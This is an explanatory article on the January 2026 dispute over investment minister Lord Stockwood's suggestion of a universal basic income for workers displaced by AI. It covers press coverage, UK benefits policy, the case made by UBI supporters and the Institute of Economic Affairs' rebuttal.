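# Criticism of Lord Stockwood's January 2026 remarks on universal basic income and AI job losses

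## What Lord Stockwood said and how it was reported

In late January 2026 Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, told the Financial Times (FT) that "some sort of" universal basic income might be needed for workers whose jobs artificial intelligence (AI) takes over. Stockwood, a technology executive, had been appointed by the Labour government a few months earlier. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to every individual, with no means test and no duty to work. UBI was not government policy, and Stockwood did not claim that it was. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, rejected both his forecast and his remedy, and newspaper commentators objected to the prospect of many people living on state payments.

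Supporters and opponents of UBI define it in much the same way. Mureithi (2026) describes a payment that everyone receives "irrespective of employment status or wealth" in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, written for the Basic Income Earth Network, an international association of people interested in the idea. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, has a similar name but works differently. It is means-tested, so the amount shrinks as the recipient's income and savings rise. People can claim it in or out of work, and 3.1 million claimants, or 37.8%, had jobs in January 2026, according to figures that the employment minister Diana Johnson gave to MPs, in Westminster Brief's *Universal Credit*. Claimants who are able to work usually have duties, such as looking for a job, and can lose money if they neglect them. Officials call the duties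 "conditionality" and the penalties "sanctions".

Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job to a computer program while a nurse keeps his. Under the present system, the bookkeeper can claim Universal Credit if her savings are low enough, but she must look for work, and the payment falls once she finds it. The nurse probably gets nothing. With a UBI, both would receive the same sum every month, whether or not the bookkeeper had a job. The state would then take back some or all of the nurse's payment in tax, as Sam Gregory explains in Big Issue's *Could Andy Burnham introduce a universal basic income?* (2026).

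### The minister

Stockwood came to government from business. According to his official biography, *Lord Stockwood*, he held leadership and board roles at Simply Business (an online insurance broker), Match.com, Skyscanner and lastminute.com, and invested in young technology companies. It also lists him as co-owner and former chair of Grimsby Town Football Club. He grew up on a council estate in Grimsby, a port in the north-east of England. In City AM's *Investment minister Jason Stockwood*, an interview from about six weeks after his appointment, he traced his Labour values to what he had received from the state as a young man: "Welfare state, free school meals, free university". He also said he was trying to stay away from politics.

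Lord Stockwood took office on 6 September 2025 with a seat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, and a post split between the Treasury and the Department for Business and Trade. His job was to attract investment. The Department for Work and Pensions is responsible for benefits, so UBI was outside his brief, although the Treasury would have had to fund it. He did have a personal interest in the subject, and told the FT that he took the job partly to make sure somebody was preparing the country and its workforce for rapid change.

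### The interview, phrase by phrase

The FT's article, *Universal basic income needed to cushion blow from AI job losses*, opens with Stockwood's remarks, which amount to only a few lines. He expected AI to bring "bumpy" changes to society and thought "some sort of concessionary arrangement with jobs that go immediately" would be unavoidable. He did not say what the concession would be or who would grant it. The word "immediately" suggests he was concerned about speed, since workers whose jobs disappear within a month have less chance to retire or move into another trade than those whose trade declines over twenty years.

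He then said that the government would undoubtedly need to give careful thought to "how we soft-land those industries that go away", presumably meaning how to let them shrink without ruining the people in them. As examples of what this thinking might produce, he mentioned "some sort of" UBI and, "as well", some sort of "life-long mechanism" that would let people retrain. His wording leaves it unclear whether the mechanism is an entitlement to training or an income that lasts for life. Later reports resolved this ambiguity in different ways. *Fortune* printed "lifelong learning mechanism", though the word "learning" is not in the FT's version. The weekly *Eastern Eye* paraphrased it as a "lifelong support mechanism" and put "or" between it and the basic income, which turns two parts of a package into alternatives.

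Lord Stockwood made the last of the remarks when the FT asked him whether colleagues in government were considering the need for UBI. He replied that "people are definitely talking about it", but did not say who they were or whether the discussions were formal. The FT added that he had previously suggested technology companies could pay for a UBI through a windfall levy, a special tax on unusually large profits.

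Most of this describes targeted help for workers displaced by machines or software, since it concerns jobs "that go immediately" and industries "that go away". That help could take familiar forms, such as a larger redundancy payment, a year's wage top-up, or a grant for taking a course. A UBI would go to everyone, including nurses and the owner of the company that sold the bookkeeping program.

Stockwood may have meant a UBI in the full sense, which has the advantage that workers are already receiving it when they lose their jobs. Or he may have used the phrase loosely, for any income that the state guarantees to people who lose their jobs to AI. The words "some sort of" favour the loose reading, as does everything he said about industries. But he had thought about UBI enough to suggest a tax to fund it, so he presumably knew that "universal" means everyone receives it. It is unclear from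 the interview which he meant.

Which criticisms apply depends on which kind of payment he meant. If he meant a payment for displaced workers only, the cost of paying every adult in the country is not an objection to his idea, but he needs to explain who would qualify. An official would have to decide whether a particular job was lost because of AI, a bad year or a cheaper supplier abroad. If he meant a payment for everyone, nobody would have to make that decision, but the cost would include paying the whole population.

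### What the reports made of it

The FT's headline used the word "needed" and attributed the view to the minister, which is a little stronger than what he said. He called the "concessionary arrangement" and careful thinking unavoidable, but only suggested UBI as a way to proceed from there. The Guardian used "could". Eastern Eye was more cautious still. Its article, *UK may consider universal basic income as AI disrupts jobs*, said Britain "could one day consider" the policy and stated three times that the government had not adopted it. "Could" is perhaps slightly too weak, since the minister said "undoubtedly" and "have to".

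On the morning of 29 January, the broadcaster GB News ran the story under the headline *Universal basic income backed by Labour minister* (O'Donnell, 2026). O'Donnell wrote that Stockwood had confirmed that the government was "actively discussing the introduction of the benefit". Stockwood had told the FT that people were talking about it, which could be true with or without a formal discussion. The article also mixes the two meanings of the proposal. It begins with a safety net for workers whose jobs AI may destroy and ends with an estimate of the cost of paying every working-age adult in the country.

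*Fortune*, an American business magazine, made similarly strong claims. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*, reported that the minister "calls for" UBI and that the government "is weighing" its introduction. She had not interviewed Stockwood herself, and she made clear that she was relying on what he had told the Financial Times.

The next report omitted that detail. *Musk Warned About AI Replacing Jobs, Now UK Prepares Universal Basic Income*, published by IBTimes UK, the British edition of the International Business Times, says Stockwood has "confirmed to Fortune" that officials are considering support measures. It also says the government is "reportedly exploring" a UBI pilot, a trial of the payment with a limited number of people. Rogelberg's article supports neither statement. The pilots it discusses are American, and she cites the Stanford Basic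 Income Lab's count of 163. IBTimes UK gives no other source for a British pilot, and Stockwood's quoted remarks don't mention one, so the claim should be disregarded.

Some quotations attributed to Stockwood are also doubtful. An AI news site, in an article headed *UK Investment Minister Proposes Universal Basic Income*, described the newspaper interview as a "briefing" and printed whole sentences in quotation marks that appear neither in the FT's account of his remarks on UBI nor in the reports by GB News, *Fortune* and *Eastern Eye*. Those sentences make him sound far more committed to the policy than he was. O'Donnell and Rogelberg both quote a longer remark about AI and inequality alongside his earlier suggestion of a levy on technology companies, without naming the interview the remark came from. He may well have said it, but the quotation does not show that he said it to the FT in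 January.

### The government he was speaking for

Ministers had answered questions about UBI before Lord Stockwood's remarks. In June 2025 an MP asked the Treasury how a basic income would affect consumer spending and local growth. Parallel Parliament's *Basic Income* (2025) records Emma Reynolds's reply that UBI "is not a government policy" and that the Treasury had therefore made no assessment of it. Two days later Alison McGovern answered a similar question for the Department for Work and Pensions, which the website republished on a separate page, also titled *Basic Income* (2025). She wrote that the department was not considering UBI "as an alternative social security system".

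Both answers came about seven months before the interview, and neither strictly contradicts it. A department can decline to consider UBI as a replacement for the benefits system while people in other departments think about it as a response to AI. But neither answer gives any sign of preparatory work that Stockwood's colleagues could have been discussing.

Benefits policy at the time was also moving towards more conditions, whereas a UBI is paid without them. On 3 February, within a week of the FT article, Baroness Smith of Malvern answered a question about young people on Universal Credit who turn down a work placement under a government scheme. She wrote that existing sanctions and "the full conditionality regime" would apply to them (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Leicester asks about employment and social security*, 2026).

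Stockwood was not alone in worrying about jobs that month. Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, had warned of a "new era of mass unemployment". In the week of the interview, Morgan Stanley published figures on British job losses from AI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted "unusually painful" disruption. Khan later softened his tone, and in a statement from the second half of the year he listed those who "predict mass unemployment" among the people who do not help Londoners to prepare.

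The government's own line was more hopeful. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, accepted that some jobs would go, but the FT quoted her as saying that "more jobs will be created than will go". She added that she was not complacent. The quoted words do not appear in the published text of her 28 January address, *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (2026). The closest passage is "Some jobs will go. Others will be created in their place." She did not say there that new jobs would outnumber those lost, though elsewhere in the speech she said that AI would create "more good jobs".

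Her remedies were training for 10 million workers by 2030 and a new Future of Work Unit, a team in her department that would study AI's effect on jobs and coordinate help across government. She repeated both to MPs a week later, according to Westminster Brief's *AI* (2026). She did not mention a basic income on either occasion. Stockwood agreed with her about retraining but also raised the idea of a basic income.

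### Where the policy stands in December 2026

Stockwood is no longer a minister. Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 (Lawless, 2026, *Burnham caps busy first week as UK's new prime minister*). Stockwood's two government posts ended the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Stockwood*, though he still sits in the House of Lords. Chris McDonald took over the investment brief and combined it with science and innovation. Kendall also left the government, and Burnham scrapped her department, as The Entrepreneurs Network's *Burnham’s First Cabinet* reported.

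The change of leader appeared to favour UBI. As mayor, Burnham had told pupils and parents at a school in Wigan that it was "an idea whose time has come", Mahmood reported in *The ‘time has come’ for a Universal Basic Income says Andy Burnham*. He was speaking after the Covid pandemic, as living costs rose, and his concern was for people on zero-hours contracts (which guarantee no minimum of work) and people with three jobs who still could not be sure of paying the rent, rather than for people who had lost work to AI, as Stockwood's was. He argued that a basic income would put "a solid foundation beneath everybody". He clearly meant it for everyone, whereas Stockwood's remarks were ambiguous on this point. Two days after Burnham took office, Gregory asked in the Big Issue whether he would now introduce it.

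So far he has not, and there is no public sign that he intends to. His first appointments, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), put John Healey in charge of the Treasury and kept Starmer's Work and Pensions Secretary, Pat McFadden, in his post. In late August the Labour MP Afzal Khan asked McFadden's department what it was doing about the risk that AI would displace workers, which gave it a clear opportunity to propose a basic income. Andrew Western's reply of 8 September, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), listed an AI Economics Institute to study the effects on the labour market, free training in AI skills, and apprenticeships and job placements for young people, but no new cash payment. The omission does not show that everyone in government has stopped discussing UBI, but the reply does show which measures ministers were willing to endorse publicly.

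The clearest evidence on benefits themselves came in November, when the government backed a 278-page review of the system by Alan Milburn, a former Labour cabinet minister. Milburn proposes a means-tested Youth Allowance, which young people would receive in return for accepting obligations. They could earn a certain amount from part-time work before the payment began to fall. In *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, another article for the Basic Income Earth Network, Lee (2026) treats UBI as the alternative the review passed over and objects that a means-tested payment will continue to penalise young people for improving their circumstances.

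## The case for a basic income when AI takes jobs

Stockwood suggested a basic income to the Financial Times without giving an argument for one. The best argument open to him is that AI may destroy jobs quickly, nobody can predict whose, and existing benefits miss many of the people who would lose their work, while the profits go to the owners of the technology. If the state taxed those profits and paid everyone the same sum, it would protect people who lost their jobs without having to work out whether AI was the cause. No single supporter makes the whole argument in this form, but each part has defenders, some of them on the free-market right.

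### Losses that nobody can predict

Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told *Fortune* for its report on Stockwood's remarks that a UBI could be a pragmatic answer to AI job losses, especially because nobody knows how many people will lose their jobs or how long they will be out of work. If a government knew that 40,000 bookkeepers would be out of work for eighteen months, it could design a scheme for them. Without that knowledge, it may do better with a payment that people are already receiving when the losses come.

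Uncertainty about jobs is also harmful in itself, argues Steve Hutchinson, a former detective who now manages AI products at a technology company. In *Towards Human Flourishing*, a March 2026 article for the Labour group Mainstream, he writes that people who are unsure of their jobs put all their energy into the present and stop planning. He says Labour's best reforms, such as the NHS, gave people stability, and a regular universal payment would continue that tradition. People whose work a machine could do might then care for their parents or start a business.

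His evidence that AI job losses have begun is weaker. He reports that graduate positions at Britain's 100 leading employers have fallen by a quarter in three years, and that unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds stands at 16.1%. But he also says that youth unemployment has been rising since 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and he blames slow growth and underinvestment, among other things. He accepts that AI's longer-term effect on unemployment is still to come. His figures show a labour market poorly placed to absorb a shock, but they don't show that AI has caused one.

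### People the present system misses

Marinescu objects that unemployment insurance depends on a record of previous employment. The long-term unemployed may not qualify, nor may young people, whose jobs she thinks could be particularly easy to automate. She was describing the American system. Universal Credit does not require a work record, so a British graduate who has never had a job can claim it. In Britain, the gaps come from the means test, which can exclude a bookkeeper who has a large redundancy payment or whose husband earns a good salary.

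Others qualify but never receive the money. In *Basic income and AI-induced unemployment*, Axiotes, Woodruff and Santens say that around a quarter of eligible people fail to get through the bureaucracy of modern welfare systems, while Child Benefit reaches almost everyone it is meant for. They blame income tests, which governments introduce to direct money to those who need it.

The Common Sense Policy Group, a team of academics and campaigners at Northumbria University, objects more to the duties and penalties. The group published *A Common Sense Review of 2025* (2026) on 2 February, within a week of the FT interview. The review reports long-term evidence linking a secure income to better mental and physical health. It also describes a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages that differ in several features so that researchers can infer how much each feature matters.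 Respondents consistently preferred packages with fewer conditions on benefits, although ministers were adding conditions. This is useful evidence about conditions, but people who dislike sanctions may not be willing to pay for a UBI.

The group was arguing for a basic income before Stockwood spoke, and its case does not rest on AI. Two weeks earlier, its members Howard Reed and Elliott Johnson had discussed a three-tier transition to UBI, and how it would interact with Universal Credit, on a podcast by the campaigner Richard Murphy. Murphy wrote on Tax Research UK (2026) that the conversation left him less sure that the policy was unaffordable. Johnson returned to the subject on Times Radio on 15 February, where his message, according to the Common Sense Policy Group's *Media Coverage* page, was that a basic income is needed, popular and politically feasible. The pilot that the group and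 its partners proposed to Burnham in 2025, while he was still a mayor, did not focus on AI either. It would have given up to 200 homeless people £1,600 a month for two years, which might show a good deal about homelessness but little about how a basic income would help accountants who lose their jobs to AI.

### Who owns the gains

Stockwood's own argument is about inequality. In the earlier remark that O'Donnell quotes, he acknowledged that AI could create wealth but warned of a more immediate danger, that it "makes a really small cohort of super-wealthy elites even wealthier", because they control both the capital and the technology. When a program replaces a bookkeeper, some of her salary becomes profit for her employer or revenue for the software company. She has no claim on either unless she owns shares.

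This worry has a precedent. White (2025), whose book on digital inequality argues for a UBI, recalls that early commentators expected the internet to favour small, innovative companies, but large corporations benefited most. The shift also threatens public finances. International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026) reported that Jones, a former cabinet minister, warned in September that if automation eliminates jobs faster than new ones appear, tax revenue will fall just as more people need benefits. A state that relies on taxing wages would then have to tax something else, and Stockwood's windfall levy on technology companies is one option.

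Some campaigners add that companies need customers. Mureithi argues that households with less income spend less, so businesses that save on wages eventually lose sales, and that a UBI would restore purchasing power. Marinescu, who is more doubtful, told Rogelberg that people on low incomes can raise their spending only modestly when they receive such payments, because many are in debt. Repaying debt is a good use of the money, but it does not increase companies' sales.

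Gavin Oldham, writing for Share Radio (2026) in the week after the interview, replied directly to Stockwood, sharing his concern about concentrated wealth but rejecting the levy. He asked why technology companies, which create most of their wealth outside Britain, should submit to a British tax on it. This is a serious difficulty for any plan to fund a British UBI from the worldwide profits of Californian companies, but a less serious one for a tax on their British sales. Parliament introduced such a tax in 2020, on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, though a tax of this kind reaches only the British part of the windfall.

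Oldham would rather give people shares in the companies, in return for the data and creative work that the companies have harvested from them. People would have to hold the shares for a set period and would receive dividends. The Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in August, also to share the wealth (*A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne, 2026). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI and for years an advocate of UBI, no longer thinks that fixed cash payments are enough by themselves and prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a share of AI's productive power, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). All three accept that AI's owners may take too much of the gain, but none concludes that the remedy is a UBI. Stockwood's inequality argument is a reason to share the gains, but it does not establish how to share them. Cash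 has the advantage that a displaced worker can pay the rent with it, whereas dividends rise and fall with the industry.

### Whether the winners would pay

Marinescu also fears, in what may be the most damaging objection, that people who benefit from AI will later ask, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" She added that nobody yet knows exactly who will win and who will lose. This is a reason to act early, because people agree more readily to insure one another before they know who will need the help. But large shareholders in AI companies can already make a good guess. In May, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos said on television that doubling his taxes would not help a teacher in Queens, though he did want the lower-earning half of Americans to pay no federal income tax. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) includes his view among those of several rich technologists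 who predict upheaval and prefer "shared abundance" to wealth taxes.

In an essay published in the week of Stockwood's interview, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told billionaires that if they did not support a good version of a tax on AI wealth, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". Fortune (2026) reported the essay and noted that Anthropic and most other companies that only build AI models were then making heavy losses. Anthropic had told investors that it expected to break even by the end of 2028. A windfall levy raises nothing from a company that makes no profit, so jobs could disappear several years before the money arrives. Established technology companies make large profits, so a levy could start with them, but the state would probably have to pay for the first years of a UBI from ordinary taxes or borrowing.

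Marinescu sees another advantage in taxing the companies that benefit from AI. The tax would slow the adoption of AI at work, which should mean fewer mass layoffs and more time for people to find other jobs. But slower adoption would presumably also mean smaller gains to tax, so the more the tax protects jobs, the less a government can rely on it to fund a generous payment.

### Support from the free-market right

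Like the Institute of Economic Affairs, the Adam Smith Institute is a free-market think tank, but it has advocated a basic income for years, at first to simplify the welfare system. Its article on AI unemployment is by Connor Axiotes of the institute, Nikhil Woodruff of the UBI Centre and PolicyEngine, and Scott Santens of the American campaign group Humanity Forward. The article is undated, but its references place it in about 2023, before Stockwood became a minister.

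Axiotes and colleagues argue that governments do not know what form the disruption will take. Unconditional cash works whether AI destroys jobs or cuts the pay of people who keep them. Better unemployment insurance might be enough in the first case, but it will not help in the second.

They also dispute the idea that means-testing is cheap and a UBI extravagant. Suppose a claimant receives £400 a month and loses 55p of it for every pound she earns. If she earns £200, her benefit falls by £110 and she has £490. If the state instead paid her £400 unconditionally and taxed her earnings at 55%, she would pay £110 in tax and again have £490. Means-testing therefore amounts to an unconditional payment combined with a very high tax rate that only claimants face. The equivalence ends at earnings of about £727, where the means-tested benefit runs out. Above that, the UBI continues, and the state has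 to recover it through taxes on better-paid people.

The article openly assumes that AI will surpass humans at every task and that the economy is "static", meaning that no new jobs with a liveable income replace the old ones. Mass unemployment follows almost by definition from these assumptions. The taxes it considers would also fund only small payments relative to the problem it describes. A 1% tax on land values would fund £24 a week for each person, and a carbon tax of £100 a tonne would fund £11. Neither payment would replace a bookkeeper's salary, and neither tax falls specifically on AI profits.

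Germany's conservative chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who is usually cautious about UBI, has said the question deserves serious consideration. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested that an unconditional income could cushion the disruption (Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, reports both). But left and right do not necessarily want the same policy. Axiotes and colleagues would abolish much of the existing benefits system in exchange for a basic income, which would matter a great deal to a disabled claimant who now receives more than the standard amount.

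These supporters were not responding to Stockwood's critics. Marinescu assessed the policy Stockwood had raised but did not address the objections of the Institute of Economic Affairs or the newspaper commentators. Hutchinson names neither Stockwood nor his critics, and the Adam Smith Institute's article predates the dispute.

### A temporary shock and a permanent payment

The argument is weakest when it goes from supporting some workers through a period of disruption to paying everyone permanently. Suppose AI removes half of Britain's bookkeeping jobs in two years. The bookkeepers who lose their jobs will need money while they retrain or look for other work. That doesn't show that nurses need a monthly payment too, or that anyone will still need one in 2050.

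Mureithi opens a case for UBI with a forecast by Andrea Nahles, head of Germany's employment agency. Nahles expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over fifteen years but thinks a similar number of new ones may emerge, so the total would hardly change. The problem, as Mureithi says, is that people who lose the old jobs may lack the skills for the new ones. Training and a temporary income would deal with much of that.

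Amodei takes a similar position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a second essay, published in mid-2026 and mainly about American policy. He says governments should first measure the losses properly, then try to slow them with tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and with wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. He thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary only if displacement is large and "permanently drives down the demand for labor". Even then, he speaks of support for "a significant fraction of the labor force", and he mentions UBI as one mechanism, alongside accounts that give everyone some capital.

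His company attached numbers to the idea. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out what the American government should do at three levels of disruption:

| Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Training grants, wage insurance, incentives to retain workers, wider access to capital accounts |
| About 10% | Expanded unemployment insurance, help for particular sectors, relief for basic needs |
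| Unprecedented | Lasting income replacement, which might include a basic income or shares in AI wealth |

British unemployment was 5.2% when Hutchinson wrote in March, which would put the country on the lowest level of the scale, whatever the cause. The scale was not designed for Britain, and Anthropic warns that pay and job security can deteriorate while people stay employed. Amodei also sells AI, so he has an interest in people believing it is powerful. But he proposes taxing companies like his own, and he does not recommend a UBI for a temporary shock.

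Supporters can reply that nobody will know at first whether a job shock is temporary, and that people will need income before it becomes clear. That is a good reason to have help ready, but a government could pay unemployed people for as long as jobs were scarce without paying everyone else. It also would not have to decide who lost their job to AI, because a benefit for people out of work can ignore the reason, as Universal Credit largely does. A UBI's advantage here is narrower than its supporters suggest. It would reach people with savings, people whose partners earn too much for them to qualify for other help, and people who never claim.

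Speed is also a problem for the supporters. Hutchinson wants a gradual transition to universal payments to avoid upsetting the economy, and Axiotes and colleagues allow five to ten years. Neither plan would help a worker whose job goes "immediately", in Stockwood's word, unless the transition had begun long before.

A permanent payment to everyone needs a lasting justification, and Mureithi offers one by separating compensation for lost jobs from a share in what AI produces. Santens makes a similar claim in the Adam Smith Institute's article, calling UBI a "rightful dividend" for the data we all supplied to train the models. If he is right, the nurse is owed her share for as long as the models make money, even though her job is safe, and would be owed it even if AI destroyed no jobs. Stockwood's warning about super-wealthy elites supports such a payment much better than his remarks about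 a soft landing for dying industries do.

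## The Institute of Economic Affairs' case against it

The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) answered Stockwood twice. On 30 January 2026 it released a 43-minute podcast, *Can Britain's Economy Recover?*, in which its director general, David Frost, and its editorial director, Kristian Niemietz, discussed whether AI made a basic income necessary. Two days later its newsletter carried a written reply by Niemietz. *Universal Basic Income?* mainly argues that new technology moves jobs from one industry to another without reducing their number, and that a UBI would encourage people to do things that nobody wants to pay for.

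Niemietz's byline includes the words "Views my own", and the IEA says in its papers that it has no corporate view. IEA authors disagree about basic income, so it would be a mistake to treat the article as the institute's policy.

### What Niemietz took Stockwood to mean

Niemietz begins with the Financial Times's report of talks within government about UBI, then writes that "Stockwood and his allies" believe AI will lead to mass unemployment and that UBI is the best way to cushion the blow. Stockwood's quoted words are weaker on both points. He spoke of jobs that go immediately and industries that go away, which can happen while total employment holds steady. In *Universal basic income needed to cushion blow from AI job losses*, the phrase "mass unemployment" is Sadiq Khan's, and the wording about cushioning the blow comes from the headline.

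Stockwood also did not name any allies or rank UBI above other remedies. He mentioned it alongside retraining, which makes sense only if he expected there to be jobs to retrain for.

Niemietz's first argument is a reply to the claim that the total number of jobs will fall. A minister who expects bookkeeping to shrink while other trades grow could accept the whole argument and still want to help the bookkeepers. A better target was Dario Amodei's description of AI as a "general labour substitute for humans", which the same FT report quoted. If he is right, machines could do both the new jobs and the old ones.

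### Cheaper services and new jobs

Niemietz observes that job losses in an industry and efficiency improvements can be the same event, although the first sounds bad and the second sounds great. When fewer people can do the same work, the work costs less. If the industry is reasonably competitive, firms will "in due course" have to lower their prices, and customers can spend the difference on things they could not previously afford. Because somebody has to provide those things, employment shifts to other industries, its overall level stays about the same, and "everyone is richer".

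Suppose self-employed people pay £100m a year for bookkeeping, and all of it goes to 2,500 bookkeepers earning £40,000 each. A program that costs almost nothing to run then halves the work. Firms need only 1,250 bookkeepers, and competition brings the total price down to £50m. The plumbers and hairdressers who buy the service get the same bookkeeping as before and have £50m more to spend on other things, perhaps restaurant meals. If all of that money becomes wages of £40,000, it pays for 1,250 new jobs, as many as bookkeeping lost.

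The sum comes out neatly because it assumes that firms pass on the whole saving, customers spend all of it on something new, and people do the new work. The table below changes one assumption at a time. Bookkeeping loses 1,250 jobs in every row, and the table leaves out any jobs created when companies or banks use their share of the money.

| Case | Customers save | New wages | New jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
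| All three assumptions hold | £50m | £50m | 1,250 |
| Weak competition: the price falls only to £90m | £10m | £10m | 250 |
| Weak demand: customers leave half the saving in the bank | £50m | £25m | 625 |
| Machines do most of the new work | £50m | £10m | 250 |

Competition is the only condition Niemietz states himself. If a single company owns the program and cuts the price only to £90m, it keeps £40m a year. Its owners may spend or invest that money, which also creates jobs, though perhaps in California rather than Grimsby. So weak competition affects who gets richer more clearly than it affects how many people have work. Stockwood also worried about who gets richer, but Niemietz does not discuss that or the windfall levy.

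Fresh demand is a fairly safe assumption over a long period, and Niemietz's main example is eating out. In 2025 the polling company YouGov published a report on how British people of different generations eat out. Niemietz says such a report would have made no sense three generations ago, because the official survey of family spending in the 1950s had no category for dining out. People did eat out, but it took too small a share of the average household's budget to need one. Most of the money went on necessities. He says much the same about leisure and entertainment as a whole.

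The example is good evidence that people find new things to buy as they get richer, and that large industries can grow to sell them. It is weaker evidence about what happens to the workers who lose their jobs along the way. Dining out took decades to grow, and a restaurant that opened in 1985 did not help a man whose factory had closed in 1960. Demand can also help workers sooner than Niemietz suggests, and in their existing occupation. If people who used to do their own accounts start paying for bookkeeping at the new price, and the amount of work doubles, all 2,500 bookkeepers keep their jobs.

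The growth of the restaurant trade doesn't show whether people or machines will do the new work, because it created jobs for cooks and waiters when no machine could replace them. Niemietz acknowledges the view that AI differs from the computers of the 1980s and the internet of the 1990s. "Maybe so," he writes, and he accepts that this would be a good enough reason "to do something", though not to adopt a policy with potentially much bigger downsides. He doesn't say what should be done, and he offers no employment data on AI.

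Even if all three assumptions hold, "everyone is richer" is an overstatement. If the restaurants paid £25,000 a year, the extra £50m would support 2,000 jobs, more than bookkeeping lost. But a bookkeeper who took one of those jobs would earn £15,000 a year less, and cheaper accounts would not make up for that.

An earlier IEA paper, Stephen Davies's *Universal Basic Income* (2019), was more careful on this point. Davies, then the institute's head of education, reported that most economists expected AI to follow the usual pattern and create more jobs than it destroyed. He added that even so "the transition costs will be considerable", and he thought that how to help the short-term victims was a major question. Stockwood raised a very similar question when he talked about a soft landing. Niemietz's theory explains why there may be jobs in ten years' time, but not how the bookkeeper will pay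 her rent next month.

On the podcast, Niemietz and Frost had also disputed claims that AI would help the British economy recover, chiefly because of the country's energy policy and other structural problems. This is slightly at odds with the argument that efficiency makes everyone richer. But it also gives people less reason to fear for their jobs, since a technology that saves little labour displaces few workers.

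### Work that other people will pay for

Niemietz does not claim that a UBI would make people idle. Its supporters often argue that people don't need economic incentives to work because they naturally want to accomplish things, and he agrees with them about human nature. "Of course people would do something," he writes. What worries him is the choice of activity. A UBI would "sever the link between our activities and market demand", and far more people would want to be novelists, musicians, artists, actors or full-time political activists, in fields that already have too many. Others would write Substack newsletters about wine, he adds, before admitting that this is a bad example. (He was writing on Substack.)

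The idea behind this is that people learn from their pay what others want from them. Suppose a care worker earns £24,000 a year but would rather write novels, which would bring in £4,000. She can't live on £4,000, so she stays at the care home. With a UBI of £12,000 she would have £16,000 as a novelist, and she might decide that was enough. She could work as hard as ever, but readers would pay £4,000 for her novels, whereas the care home had paid £24,000 for her work, and taxpayers would cover most of her living costs.

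"Sever" is too strong a word, because she would receive the UBI at the care home too. Before any extra tax, she would have £36,000 there and £16,000 at her desk. The job would still pay £20,000 more, though she could now afford to turn it down.

How many people would give up a job to write novels depends on the size of the payment, which Niemietz does not specify. One of the schemes that Davies reviewed in 2019 would have paid £48 a week, or about £2,500 a year, and very few people could do so on that. Many more could on £1,600 a month, the sum in an English trial that another critic attacked in 2023.

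Niemietz's two claims support each other more than he points out. His account of technology depends on redundant bookkeepers taking jobs in restaurants or wherever else customers are spending the money, and they may be slower to move if a UBI lets them afford to stay at home and paint. But that support disappears if he is wrong about jobs, because few employers would need those bookkeepers in an economy where AI does most of the work that people now do for pay. The harm he predicts would be smallest in the circumstances that make people ask for a UBI, so it is a poor answer to those who think AI really is different from earlier technologies.

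Market demand is also an incomplete guide to what is useful. Steve Hutchinson, the Labour supporter of UBI, hopes that people would use their freedom to care for their parents. A man who left a warehouse job to do that would be doing valuable work that nobody pays him for. Niemietz's examples are all of people following an artistic vocation, a hobby or a political cause. On the podcast he called the result a "self-indulgence economy", a phrase that fits the wine writer much better than someone caring for a parent.

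Critics of UBI still argue that it would encourage idleness. Jamie Whyte, a senior research fellow at the IEA, says "the obvious objection" to a liveable income for everyone is that "many will stop working". In the IEA's *New basic income experiment likely pointless*, he argues that production could fall so far that the population would become poor and the government could not collect enough tax to keep paying the UBI. Mark Littlewood, a former director general, was closer to Niemietz's position, warning in the IEA's *The basics of universal income* that a UBI could work against an economy that encourages people "to work productively if they possibly can".

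The left has also made this objection. Davies reports that Tom Kibasi, then at the centre-left Institute for Public Policy Research, thought many recipients would become couch potatoes watching daytime television, and that people still in work would intensely resent them. Niemietz's version assumes less laziness than Kibasi's, so it is harder to refute by showing that recipients keep busy, and a trial that counted only hours of work would miss the effect he has in mind.

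### Police budgets and the Duke of Westminster

Niemietz says UBI is not inherently left-wing, and that some classical liberals like it while some Marxists oppose it. These liberals want to abolish the welfare bureaucracy and, above all, the means tests that discourage claimants from earning more. "They have a point," he writes. He prefers "a targeted, conditional safety net", though he is "not exactly in love with" it. He accepts that officials must collect and check information about people's income, assets and families, and that the system weakens the incentive to work.

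Niemietz replies that a welfare system does not become efficient merely because it is unbureaucratic. He gives the example of giving every police force in the country the same budget, whatever the local crime rate, types of crime or wages. This could save the government money on paperwork, but policing as a whole would surely become less efficient.

The analogy works well for people whose needs are greater than average. Suppose two unemployed people receive the same UBI, but one pays £450 a month in rent in Grimsby and the other pays £1,300 in London. Equal payments leave them in very different positions, as they would if one were disabled. The podcast's speakers objected that a UBI would fail groups who need additional support. A government could keep separate benefits for rent and disability, but officials would then have to assess claims, and the system would lose much of its promised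 simplicity.

The comparison with police funding fails for people whose needs are smaller than average. Niemietz objects to a system that would entitle the inventor James Dyson, the Duke of Westminster, the businessman Alan Sugar, the novelist J.K. Rowling and the former prime minister Rishi Sunak to benefits. They would receive the payment, but they would also pay tax. If the UBI were £5,000 a year and Dyson's tax bill rose by £50,000 to help fund it, he would be £45,000 worse off. A government that gave too much to a quiet county's police force could not recover the money this way, because police forces don't pay income tax. Britain already pays its state pension without a means test, including to millionaires.

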